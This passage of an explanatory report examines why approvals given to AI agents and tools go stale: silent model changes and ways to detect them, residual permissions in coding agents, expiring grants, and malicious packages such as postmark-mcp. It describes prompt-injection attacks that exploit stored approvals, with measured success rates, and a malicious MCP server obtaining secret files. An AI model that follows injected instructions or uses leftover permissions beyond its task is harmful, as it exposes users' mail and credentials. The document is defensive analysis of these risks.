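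In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. Both versions were called GPT-4o. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents that year in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure also degraded Claude's answers in 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, at their peak and went undetected for weeks, even by Anthropic.

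Providers offer model names that include a version or date so that customers can keep using the same model. A deliberate upgrade then gets a new name, and the customer decides when to switch. This makes case (d) of the mail example visible to whoever manages the agent's settings. But the provider is promising to keep the same model under each name, and users have no practical way to verify this, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out.

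In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to a different model, `Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512`. Together AI announced this in its public changelog, but an agent that kept using the old name would have received answers from the new model without any change in its configuration.

The same weights can also behave differently on different hosts. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) monitored a dated model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, at several companies in November 2025. The developer Moonshot's own endpoint (the address that serves the model) was stable, while nearly every measurement at the hosting company DeepInfra showed a change. The following month, their monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after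 a machine failed. The model itself had not been altered, and it is doubtful that a change of hardware should end an approval.

### Comparing two sets of outputs

A user who suspects a change can send the model the same prompts as before and compare the answers. Because models choose words partly at random, two sets of answers will differ even if nothing has changed. A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

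Leshin and colleagues do this with 800 short requests per measurement, spread over a fixed set of prompts. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, and compute the distance between the old and new sets. Then they mix the two sets, split them at random many times and compute the distance for each split. If the original distance is larger than almost all the random ones, the model has probably changed. The monitor adds up this evidence over successive measurements before it reports a change.

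In controlled trials, one measurement after a change was enough to detect a new model family, a new version, different serving software or a compressed model. Detecting a small reduction in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, took 18 measurements.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a much cheaper test for services that reveal log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. They send the single letter "x", request one token and compare the average estimates from different dates. Even this meaningless prompt can reveal fine-tuning (further training on new examples), because fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and running it hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

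The study checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. The hosting company Fireworks had nine likely changes across its 14 endpoints, or about two per endpoint per year. Chutes, with 71 endpoints, had 0.8 per endpoint per year. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues detects changes using only the model's ordinary output. The researchers look for prompts where two possible first words are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. Three samples of an evenly tied prompt will all show the same word a quarter of the time by chance, so the researchers used five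 prompts where they could and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, including Together AI's redirection.

A dishonest provider could try to evade such tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that serves a compressed model for only a share of requests, which makes the difference harder to detect. The provider might also recognise unusual test prompts, such as the letter "x" sent every hour, and route them to the original model. Tests that resemble ordinary requests are harder to evade. However, most of the cases above involved no deception, so cheap tests would be useful even if they caught only honest changes.

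### Why rare behaviour escapes small tests

These tests can show that a model has changed, but the approver also needs to know whether it has become more likely to do harm, which is much more expensive to measure. Suppose the manager's old model addresses 1% of messages to the wrong person and its replacement does so with 2%. To tell the two rates apart, she needs roughly this many messages from each version:

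n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For error rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 messages per version.

With 100 messages from each, she would expect one error from the old model and two from the new one, but in 13% of trials the new model would make none. Even with 800 messages per version, the number of requests in one of Leshin and colleagues' measurements, she would detect the difference less than 40% of the time. Rarer errors require much larger samples, and telling an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 messages per version.

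A model that sends twice as many messages to the wrong people is a serious problem for the manager, but she is unlikely to notice the increase from her own use. At 20 messages a day, she would need 115 working days to collect 2,300 from the new model, and the provider may have changed it again by then. A provider or a large customer can run thousands of test messages in an afternoon, with no real recipients, and can use a smaller test for change to decide when to run that evaluation.

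## The same component in changed circumstances

In case (e) of the mail example, the components are unchanged but the task is different. The agent now sends replies that it previously only drafted, under a rule that the office manager created after reading drafts. A hash comparison or a test of the model cannot detect this difference because it can only find a change in a component.

Residual authority is permission that remains usable after the task or context that justified it has ended. It differs from excessive permission, which is too broad from the start. If the manager gives the agent access to every mailbox in the office when it needs only hers, anyone who reviews the permission that day can see the mistake. Suppose instead that she asks the agent to tell forty customers about a late delivery and allows it to send email, which the job requires. A week later the agent is only sorting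 incoming mail, but it can still send. If an incoming message contains hidden instructions to forward a price list, the agent can follow them without asking her for approval.

Narrowing the permission on the first day would not have helped, because it was already as narrow as the job allowed. It needed an end. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its job requires. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, describe residual authority as a "temporal blind spot" in that principle. (They are a different team from Zhang and Zhang.)

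Case (e) combines the two faults. The rule for `compose` was already too broad on Monday, because it covered sending when the agent needed only drafts. On Friday the job did require sending, but the manager's decision had been about drafts.

### What eight coding agents remember

Zhang and colleagues compared how eight coding agents store a user's approval. They traced through each agent's source code how the user's answer becomes a stored record and where the program later checks it. They then approved actions in the normal way and replayed them with one difference at a time, to confirm which ran without a new prompt.

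| Agent | What it stores | What a later action must match | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Permission | The tool's name | Across sessions |
| Gemini CLI | Permission | The command's name, such as `chmod` | Across sessions |
| Codex | Permission | The opening words of the command | Across sessions and projects |
| OpenCode | Permission | The exact command | Within the project |
| OpenHands | Permission for the session | – | Within the conversation |
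| Cline | A configuration setting | The type of capability | While the setting stands |
| Continue | A configuration setting | The policy for the tool | While the setting stands |
| Aider | A refusal | The same prompt | Keeps no lasting permission |

A product can store a much broader permission than the user sees in the prompt. When a user of Gemini CLI permanently approves `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes who may read and write one file, the program stores a rule for `chmod` that also matches the command on other files. In Goose, permanently approving one shell command creates the even broader entry `always_allow: shell`, which covers every later shell command.

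Codex keeps more of the command, for example `python3 runner.py`, although a rule can also consist of `python3` alone. According to OpenAI, Codex splits simple chained commands and applies the strictest result, so permission for `git add` does not extend to a deletion chained to it. But Codex saves the rule in the user's home folder without recording the project, the task or the reason. A matching rule can also let the command run outside the sandbox. In a contained test by Zhang and colleagues, Codex's sandbox rejected a write outside the project folder, but the execution mode that Codex selected after a rule matched allowed it. This is partly intended, since OpenAI documents rules as a way to make exceptions to the sandbox. Still, a user may not expect an approval she gave in one project to let a command run outside the sandbox in another.

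To measure how quickly such grants build up, Zhang and colleagues used Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, as a stand-in for ordinary work. They took actions that would need approval in a fresh installation and measured what share would run without a prompt after earlier tasks. With Goose's rules, the share was 100% after a single task. With Gemini CLI's rules, it was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. Codex and OpenCode reached only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks. These two results are surprisingly close, since OpenCode requires the exact command to match and Codex requires only its opening words. The share depends on how much later work resembles earlier work as well as on how strictly the product matches actions to earlier approvals.

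### Fresh against accumulated approvals

The next experiment tested whether accumulated approvals make attacks more successful. It used 508 cases from AgentDojo, the test set that Lilienthal and Hong also used. Each case combines a user's task with a prompt injection (instructions an attacker has hidden in the data the agent reads). Each of six models attempted every case.

Zhang and colleagues wrapped the agent's tools in a layer of software that applied the approval rules. In the fresh condition, the agent had only the permissions that the current task required. In the accumulated condition, it also had permissions from up to 64 earlier, harmless tasks. If the agent tried a consequential action that no permission covered, the layer blocked it and sent the model a fixed reply.

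The user's task, the hidden instructions, the tools and the limit of ten steps were the same in both conditions. The researchers fixed the list of earlier tasks before each attack and did not check whether those tasks would produce a useful permission. Nor did the model see the stored grants, which could influence it only through the replies to blocked actions. The researchers also split the success rate into three parts, to see which of them changed:

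P(success) = P(attempt) × P(runs without a prompt | attempt) × P(success | runs)

In the fresh condition, GPT-4.1 attempted the harmful action in 36.8% of cases, but none of the attempts ran, so the success rate was zero. After 64 earlier tasks, it attempted the action in 40.8% of cases. Of these attempts, 99.5% ran without a prompt, and 68.7% of those that ran achieved the attacker's aim, giving an overall success rate of 27.9%. The attempt rate rose only slightly, so almost all of the increase in success came from the stored approvals.

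The largest increase was 35.1 percentage points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (95% confidence interval 30.6 to 39.5). That model attempted the harmful action less often as approvals accumulated, in 48% of cases, down from 90%, so more frequent attempts can't explain the increase. The increase was 0.4 points for Llama 3.3 70B and zero for Claude Sonnet 5, which attempted the harmful action in one case. Stored approvals therefore matter little for a model that ignores hidden instructions, but the person who gives an approval rarely knows which model will be using it six months later.

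The 35.1-point figure also depends on using the broadest kind of rule, which allows a tool regardless of what it acts on. The researchers repeated the test with narrower rules for all six models. The table gives the success rates after 64 earlier tasks for the four models that the attacks affected most.

| What an earlier approval covers | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
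|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | 27.9% | 35.1% | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| The tool within a wider group, such as one email domain | 8.8% | 11.6% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| The tool with one exact recipient, file or account | 2.9% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| Nothing beyond the current task | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Narrower matching removed most, but not all, of the increase. If the manager lets the agent write to her accountant about one invoice, a rule for that exact address will also match a message containing the staff's salaries. The last row is zero by design because the harmful action in every case was outside the user's current task.

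The zero in the fresh condition also results from the design, because the layer blocked every action that would have caused a prompt, and a real user might have approved some of them. The accumulated condition resembles a user who chose the lasting option every time. Answering with a plain yes doesn't add to the accumulated approvals. The increase is therefore close to the most that these approvals could add for these models and cases.

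### The live tests

Zhang and colleagues then ran 55 cases on three real products, Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, using each product's own approval system. In every case the approved action stayed the same but something it relied on changed: the program a command name led to, the contents of a script, a library, a configuration file or the working folder. A harmless marker file showed whether the altered part took effect. They ran each case five times with stored approvals and five times without, and the stored approvals raised the attack's success by 24.9 points on average.

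The broader a product's rules, the more its approvals increased success. Goose's approvals increased success in four of the five types of change and Gemini CLI's in three, while Codex showed only limited gains. The comparison between Codex and Goose is more informative because both used the same model. When a script's contents differed, the increases were 30 points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI and 90 for Goose, but these figures come from only two cases. Most of the evidence, 41 of the 55 cases, concerns altered programs and libraries.

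In these live cases, a file used by the approved command changed, as in case (b) of the mail example, so they are not pure examples of unchanged components. A harness that hashed the script would have detected the change. The AgentDojo experiment is better evidence for case (e), because only the task and the data differed.

The effect of a stored approval also depends on how the user would have answered the prompt it removed. In the one live case that Zhang and colleagues describe in full, on Goose, the program standing in for the user refused the request in the runs without stored approvals. A tired user might have accepted it, and the attack would then have succeeded with or without the stored approval. The researchers also chose earlier tasks that would produce the approval the attack needed. The 24.9 points therefore measure how much damage an existing approval can do, not how often ordinary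 work creates one that an attacker can use.

### Ending a permission with its subtask

The obvious remedy for a permission that outlives its purpose is to end it when the purpose ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a system that does this for coding agents. Portico sits between the model and its tools, and every action must pass through it. Before the work starts, somebody writes a task contract that lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, which events end such a request, and what it may never touch.

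In the paper's main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout (a limit on how long a program waits) and pass it from `src/api.py` to `src/serialization.py`.

1. At the start the agent can use `src/api.py`, the test for that file and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some notes on packaging. Portico refuses, because the contract rules them out.
3. It requests access to `src/serialization.py`. The contract provides for this, so Portico issues handles, references that each permit one kind of access to one file.
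4. The agent reads and edits the file through these handles.
5. The tests pass. Portico withdraws the handles, and they disappear from the options it shows the model.
6. The agent tries to use an old handle. Portico refuses before anything happens to the file.

The agent did not need access to the second file at step 1, needed it at step 4 and no longer needed it at step 6, although the file's name, the tool and the model stayed the same. A fixed list of permitted files would have had to allow access for the whole task or not at all.

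Portico extends, ends or reopens a permission only in response to trusted events, such as the result of a test that Portico started, a decision by an authenticated person, or a signal from the software that manages the workflow. A statement in the model's output that it still needs the permission, or that it has finished, does not trigger any of these changes.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to read a file again after its permission should have ended, Portico refused all ten times and the other version allowed it all ten times. In six further tests with forbidden writes, Portico blocked all six and the other version allowed them all. Six runs with a live model, covering file writes, changes to the version history and network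 access, had the same result. This difference is expected, since the versions differ only in whether they withdraw permissions. The tests confirm that the mechanism works, but they do not measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission in practice.

Portico's lower completion rates are more informative. On controlled coding tasks, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with Portico and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. In a supplementary set of tests on real software projects, it completed 31 of 42 runs with Portico and all 42 with a version that never withdrew permissions. Some permissions ended too early, some were too narrow, and in some runs the agent had no way to request what it needed. When Portico started with very few permissions and could not add any during the task, the agent completed only 21% of the controlled coding runs.

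If the contract allows too much, Portico does too. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write. Portico can only handle actions that pass through it and that it can classify, and its evaluation covered only coding tasks.

In the mail example, a contract could treat saving a draft and sending a message as different effects, even though `compose` does both. The agent would start with permission only to save drafts. After the manager reviewed a batch of replies, her confirmation would give the agent permission to send, which would expire once the batch was sent. Friday's change from drafting to sending would then need a separate decision.

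### Agents that run with nobody present

Many people schedule agents to work overnight or before the office opens. If every permission ended with its subtask and only a person could renew it, these agents would stop at the first permission prompt.

Current products handle this differently. Claude Code's desktop app stores approvals separately for each scheduled task. A run that lacks a permission it needs waits until the user answers the prompt, so Anthropic recommends running a new task once by hand and choosing "always allow" at each prompt. The user can later review and revoke these approvals on the task's page. According to Anthropic, when developers instead start Claude Code from a script, it refuses any call that needs approval unless they have arranged for something to approve it, such as a stored rule.

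Codex calls can also fail rather than wait for approval. OpenAI's *Automations* explains that scheduled runs never ask for approval if the organisation's policy allows them not to. They work inside the user's default sandbox, and a call that needs more than the sandbox allows fails unless a stored rule covers it. By contrast, when the agent OpenClaw runs Codex locally, it turns off both the approval prompts and the sandbox by default. OpenClaw's stated reason is the need for progress without prompts "that nobody is around to answer".

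The objection shows that a scheduled agent needs permissions that last longer than one run. That doesn't mean they should outlast the scheduled task or apply to other tasks. Claude Code partly prevents this by keeping separate approvals for each task, although the user's general allow rules also apply to scheduled runs. A task's purpose can also change while its name stays the same. A user can edit the instructions on the task's page or in a file on disk, and Anthropic's description of saved approvals does not mention a new approval prompt after such an edit. A task that summarised customer mail in May could be answering it in June with the approvals it already had. Storing a hash of the instructions with the approvals would allow the system to detect the edit.

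Portico's design does not require a person at every step either, because a workflow event can reopen a permission. The scheduler could trigger such an event at seven each morning, opening the permission to read the inbox until the summary is finished. The agent would hold the permission for a few minutes a day, although an attack during those minutes could still use it. For actions that are hard to undo, such as sending the replies, the overnight run could prepare drafts and leave the decision until the manager arrives.

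The authority of the person who gave the permission can also change. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has scheduled a data export when the organisation withdraws the authority of the agent's manager. The export should still run if the organisation had also authorised the agent directly, but not if the agent's permission came only through that manager. A list of current permissions looks the same in both cases until the withdrawal, so the system has to record where each permission came from.

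Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could make such decisions from a short extract of the events. Each test was a pair of cases with opposite correct answers, and four models each got at most 2 of 16 pairs right. When the models also received the correct decision from a trusted record, they each got 15 or 16 right. For a scheduled agent, the harness should therefore check that record before each run rather than leave the model to infer from its notes whether it still has permission.

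## Whether a good record justifies continued trust

A user who cannot see what has changed in a component can still look at how it has behaved. The office manager's mail tool has sent several hundred messages without a mistake, and she sees no reason to stop trusting it. Her reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The tool has behaved well so far.
2. It is still the same tool.
3. It is working under the same conditions.
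4. Nobody arranged its good behaviour in order to win her trust.
5. Therefore it will go on behaving well.

If one of the premises is false, the record gives little or no support to the conclusion. The manager can check only the first premise from her own experience, and even that one less thoroughly than she might think.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose `compose` has sent n messages and none went wrong. If every message has the same chance p of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible:

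p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended it to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, for judging treatments that had not yet harmed anyone. With 300 clean messages, the manager can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, 300 clean messages in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

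Three weeks' work gives her only a weak guarantee. At 20 messages a day, a 1% failure rate means one misdirected message a week. To lower the limit on the failure rate to 0.1%, she would need 3,000 messages without a failure, which would take 150 working days.

She could also use the record to forecast the next run. If she starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then after n correct messages, the chance that the next m will all be correct is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 correct messages, the chance that the next 300 will all be correct is 301/601, or about half. Someone who starts with more confidence in mail software will get a higher figure, but the extra confidence does not come from the record.

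The calculation also assumes that she notices every failure. If she would notice only a share s of them, the limit rises to 3/(sn). With 300 messages and one failure in ten noticed, it is 10%. If the tool secretly copies her mail to a stranger, s is zero and no number of apparently good messages sets any limit. (The agent's own statement that a message went out correctly adds nothing here, because the agent is repeating what the tool returned.)

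### Whether the record belongs to the same component

The 300 messages count as 300 trials only if the same tool sent all of them. Help Net Security reported that the pinned server Corelight studied ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. If 300 clean uses were spread evenly over 15 sets, each set would have 20, and the rule of three would allow each a failure rate of up to 15%. Treating each set as a separate tool is too strict, since most library updates don't affect where a mail tool sends its messages. But the manager needs a reason to combine the 15 records, such as knowing what the updates contained, and the clean record itself does not provide one.

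An agent's record is evidence mainly about the conditions in which it was earned. If an agent has written three hundred good email drafts, that is evidence about its drafting, but much weaker evidence about what will happen when it starts to send email. The drafts also came from ordinary correspondence. An attacker chooses the message most likely to make the agent fail, so the failure rate on ordinary mail does not apply to that message.

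People often take one version's good record as a reason to trust everything its publisher releases. In November 2026 this reasoning failed for a publisher with an excellent record. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) describes two malicious releases of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. Version 1.26.0 was clean. Versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, both released on 17 November, contained code that collected passwords and access keys whenever Python started, even if the user never ran the framework. After PyPI quarantined the first malicious version, the attacker uploaded the second, so the attacker still had publishing access.

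The software-security company OX Security put the package's downloads at 192,534 a month. Both bad releases still used Microsoft's genuine core package, so the framework worked as usual and a developer who tested it would have found nothing wrong. Microsoft's record was good, but it covered only Microsoft's own conduct, and somebody else had produced these two versions.

### When betrayal pays

A publisher can also break the pattern deliberately. Klein and Leffler gave the basic economic explanation in 1981 for why sellers who could cheat their customers usually don't. A seller stays honest as long as the income from future sales is worth more than the gain from cheating once.

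Suppose a publisher earns b a month from a tool for as long as users trust it. Money later is worth less than money now, so the publisher multiplies each further month's income by d, a number below 1. The value of staying honest is then

b + bd + bd² + … = b/(1 − d)

If the publisher betrays the users, it takes a one-time prize and earns nothing afterwards. Betrayal therefore pays when the prize exceeds b/(1 − d). With b = $100 and d = 0.98, the threshold is $100/0.02, or $5,000.

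The threshold falls quickly when the publisher does not expect the income to last. If d = 0.9, perhaps because a competitor is about to take over the market, the threshold is only $1,000. For free software with no income, it is zero. Most unpaid maintainers never betray anyone, so money is not their only reason for honesty. Conscience, professional standing and the risk of prosecution all raise the threshold. Slow detection lowers it, because the publisher can keep earning the ordinary income while stealing.

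How much a publisher could gain by betraying its users depends on what they allow the tool to do. A tool that can only save drafts exposes little worth stealing, while one that handles all outgoing mail will eventually handle passwords, contracts and invoices. If the manager responds to a good record by widening the tool's permissions, she increases the publisher's temptation to betray her, because it could steal more while its monthly income probably stays the same.

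More users give the publisher of free software a stronger incentive to betray them, because what it could take from them grows while its income does not. If each user pays $1 a month, both grow together, and betrayal is profitable only if the publisher can take more than $50 from each user, however many users there are.

Evidence from online markets suggests that reputation has the value the model gives it. In an experiment reported in 2006, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues had an established eBay seller sell matched lots of old postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more under the usual name. In a 2010 study of eBay, Cabral and Hortaçsu found that sellers received more negative feedback shortly before they left the site than they did on average over their whole time there. This fits the model, since a seller who is about to leave has little future income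 to protect, but it could also be that sellers become careless when their businesses are failing.

The risk of losing a good record deters cheating less when a new name is easy to get. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines this problem. If a cheat can return under another name, users have to treat every newcomer with suspicion, which disadvantages honest newcomers. A package registry has the same problem if a banned publisher can open another account.

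The model also applies to case (c) of the mail example, in which the developer sells the project. An honest buyer would pay at most $5,000 for the future income, while a buyer who intends to rob the users could pay anything up to the value of the prize. If the prize is worth more than $5,000, the dishonest buyer can outbid the honest one and get the record along with the project. Tadelis similarly argued in *What's in a Name?* (1999) that if customers cannot see that a company name has changed hands, the market cannot ensure that only good firms buy good names.

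### Fifteen versions in two days

The `postmark-mcp` package, which began copying its users' mail in 2025, shows how easily somebody can produce a good record. Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an MCP server for it on GitHub when another developer copied the code and uploaded it to npm under the same name.

Koi, the security company that discovered the email theft, found nothing wrong with the first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer. According to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), the only other notable difference between 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 was a line that set the reply address. Neither the tool's definition nor its confirmation message mentioned the copy, so a user tracking the tool's record would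 have counted every stolen email as a successful send.

The postmark-mcp package had a clean record of about two days, although Koi's account suggests a long history. Koi describes tools that are legitimate for months before they turn malicious, and a package that had become part of developers' daily work. Snyk's timeline dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September 2025 and shows version 1.0.18 by 17 September. The Hacker News (2025) also dates the malicious version to 17 September. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a page in the security company's package listings, is consistent with these dates, showing that version 1.0.9 was published only eleven days before the company reported it as malware.

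Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) explains that developers generally avoid packages that are brand new or have few downloads. But this package had fifteen versions, which made it look maintained, and the account seemed to belong to a real, active developer in Paris, who had 31 other packages on npm. In the betrayal model, those other packages should have discouraged him from betraying users, because he risked his standing with everyone who used them. Snyk did advise people to consider removing them too. Koi asked the developer for an explanation and received none, so his reasons are unknown.

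The first fifteen versions worked because they used Postmark's code, so the good record was not the publisher's own work. Postmark says it had no involvement with the package and had never published its server on npm before the incident. Semgrep points out that anyone who had taken the genuine server from GitHub would have avoided the attack. Checking at the outset who had published the package would have been more useful than any amount of experience with it.

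Koi's estimate of the damage is uncertain. Koi assumed that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and concluded that about 300 organisations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day through it. Elsewhere Koi treats the 1,500 downloads as 1,500 users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* describes the same 300 organisations as 20% of "15,000 users", but 20% of 15,000 is 3,000. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads over the package's lifetime. One person can download a package many times, automated systems download packages that nobody uses, and some of the 1,643 downloads were presumably of clean versions. None of these sources counts actual victims, and the number could be far below 300.

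Lasting permission can rest on a record of one harmless request. OX Security tested Claude Code, running one of Anthropic's smaller models, Haiku 3.5, with a malicious MCP server. The server first requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". It then requested a sensitive file, such as the `.env` file in which developers often keep passwords, and received it without the user being asked again. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports Anthropic's response that "always allow" was working as documented and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary.

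### Two years of useful work

The attack on xz-utils shows the limits of relying only on records that take a long time to build. Most Linux systems include xz-utils, a small collection of free compression programs that one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained for years. The software engineer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack in his *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending patches, and most of the work that followed was useful. In 2022 several other accounts, with almost no other activity, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin had mentioned problems with his mental health and had little time for the project. By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and that March published a release.

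In February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 of xz-utils with a hidden back door. On some Linux systems, it let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote machine. Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins on a test system took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz-utils and published a warning on 29 March, before the main stable Linux releases had adopted the new version.

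At first, each of Jia Tan's patches needed Collin's approval, but by the end Jia Tan could publish a release alone. Each new permission was a reasonable response to good work, but it also increased what Jia Tan could gain by betraying the project. Jia Tan had little to lose by doing so, with no known income from the project and no known identity.

A clean record cannot distinguish an honest contributor from a patient attacker, because the attacker also behaves well until the attack. Suppose that out of 1,000 publishers, 900 are honest and competent, 90 are honest but careless, and 10 are waiting for a good moment to attack. A long trial period exposes the careless ones, and removing them makes accidents less likely. But 10 of the remaining 910 are still attackers, so their share has risen slightly, from 1.0% to 1.1%.

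Real trial periods do a little better, because they take up an attacker's time. Few criminals would work on compression software for two years for an uncertain reward, whereas almost anyone could copy Postmark's code and publish it fifteen times. A record is evidence against betrayal only if the effort of building it would outweigh what an attacker could gain by abusing it. The number of versions or downloads is a poor measure of that effort. The amount of original work and the time it took are better measures, although some attackers will put in both, as happened with xz-utils.

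### Servers with no clean version

In all these cases, the component was harmless at first, but this may not be the usual pattern. In November 2026 OX Security published *Plug and Pray*, a study of 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills, which it analysed between July and October. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 82% of the MCP servers in question were malicious in the first version OX observed, so there was no clean version to compare them with.

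The article does not specify which servers the 82% is a share of. It cannot plausibly be all MCP servers, because four out of five would then be malicious. The article also reports that prompt injection and tool poisoning appeared in 22% of "flagged MCP servers", and the 82% most likely refers to the same group. If so, it covers only servers that OX had already identified as suspicious, and does not measure the chance that a server the manager installs is malicious. The article also does not give the number of flagged servers.

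OX may also have first observed a server some time after it was published. A server that was clean in the spring, turned malicious in June and entered OX's data in July would count as malicious from the start. Such cases may be common, since OX found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines. The true share of servers that began malicious could be well below 82%.

Even so, the figure is a serious objection to relying mainly on re-checks. If a server is already malicious when it is approved on Monday and hasn't changed by Friday, a harness that compares the two versions will find them identical and let the approval continue. Only a better first check could have prevented the harm from such a server.

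A small share of malicious servers can account for most of the victims. Suppose, hypothetically, that 82 out of 100 malicious servers were bad from the start and had 10 users each, while the other 18 gained 200 users each before they became malicious. Those 18 would account for 3,600 of the 4,420 people affected, or about 81%. A component that works well for a while has more time to attract users than one whose faults somebody may notice immediately.

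Research on skills suggests that such cases can occur on a large scale. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers cloned existing skills and later added code to steal login details. Zenity Labs, the security group that found them, counted millions of installs, and one family of skills had 1.7 million downloads. Like the figures for `postmark-mcp`, these do not measure how many people were harmed.

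First checks also have limits. In *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, Constantin (2026) reports that the security company AIR built a harmless fake skill as a test and got it past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. A scanner that looks for malicious code may find nothing in a skill made of ordinary sentences. OX found no code that runs at installation in the skills it discusses, but it found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 26% of them.

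Checking who publishes a component would catch some cases that scanning misses, including `postmark-mcp`, but this is also harder for agents' tools than for older software. OX could identify a source owner for 93% of npm packages but only 70% of MCP servers. Users of the remaining servers don't know who published them and often have no code to inspect, and a few weeks of trouble-free use cannot make up for the lack of both.

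The manager should therefore do most of her checking before the first approval, and use the tool's record mainly to judge how often it makes honest mistakes. Neither the checking nor the record would have protected someone who had already installed a bad version of `postmark-mcp`. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but Koi points out that this did not remove the copies on users' machines, which could keep sending him the users' mail.

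## Expiry and revocation: the example of web certificates

Deleting `postmark-mcp` from npm left the installed copies working. The same problem arises whenever one system withdraws an approval that another relies on. Revocation means withdrawing a grant or credential before it expires. The exposure window is the period when some system still accepts a grant that should have ended. Web browsers have dealt with both for decades, because they rely on certificates that other organisations issue and may later revoke.

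### What a web certificate vouches for

When a browser connects to a shop's website, it has to check that the server belongs to whoever controls the shop's domain name. The site presents a certificate, which is a signed statement linking the domain name to a public key, and then proves that it holds the matching private key. The signature comes from a certificate authority, a company or non-profit that browsers trust for this purpose.

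For most certificates, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. It gives the applicant a random value to place in the domain's records or on a page of the site, and looks for it there. Software can do all of this without a person. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) compares the certificate to a cache, because browsers rely on the stored result of this check instead of repeating it. A saved permission rule in an agent's settings file works in a similar way.

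The stored result can become wrong before the certificate expires. A thief may copy the private key, or the owner may sell the domain. A hosting company that managed a site's certificate may still have the key after the site leaves. In each case somebody else can pose as the site if they can intercept a visitor's traffic, for instance on a shared wireless network. The authority may also discover that it should never have issued the certificate. Industry rules require it to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in some cases, but news of the revocation still has to reach the browser.

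### When the browser gets no answer

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list, in which an authority publishes the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked. Together these lists are too large for every browser to download daily. *CRLite*, a post by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, puts the total at about 300 MB in some three thousand lists.

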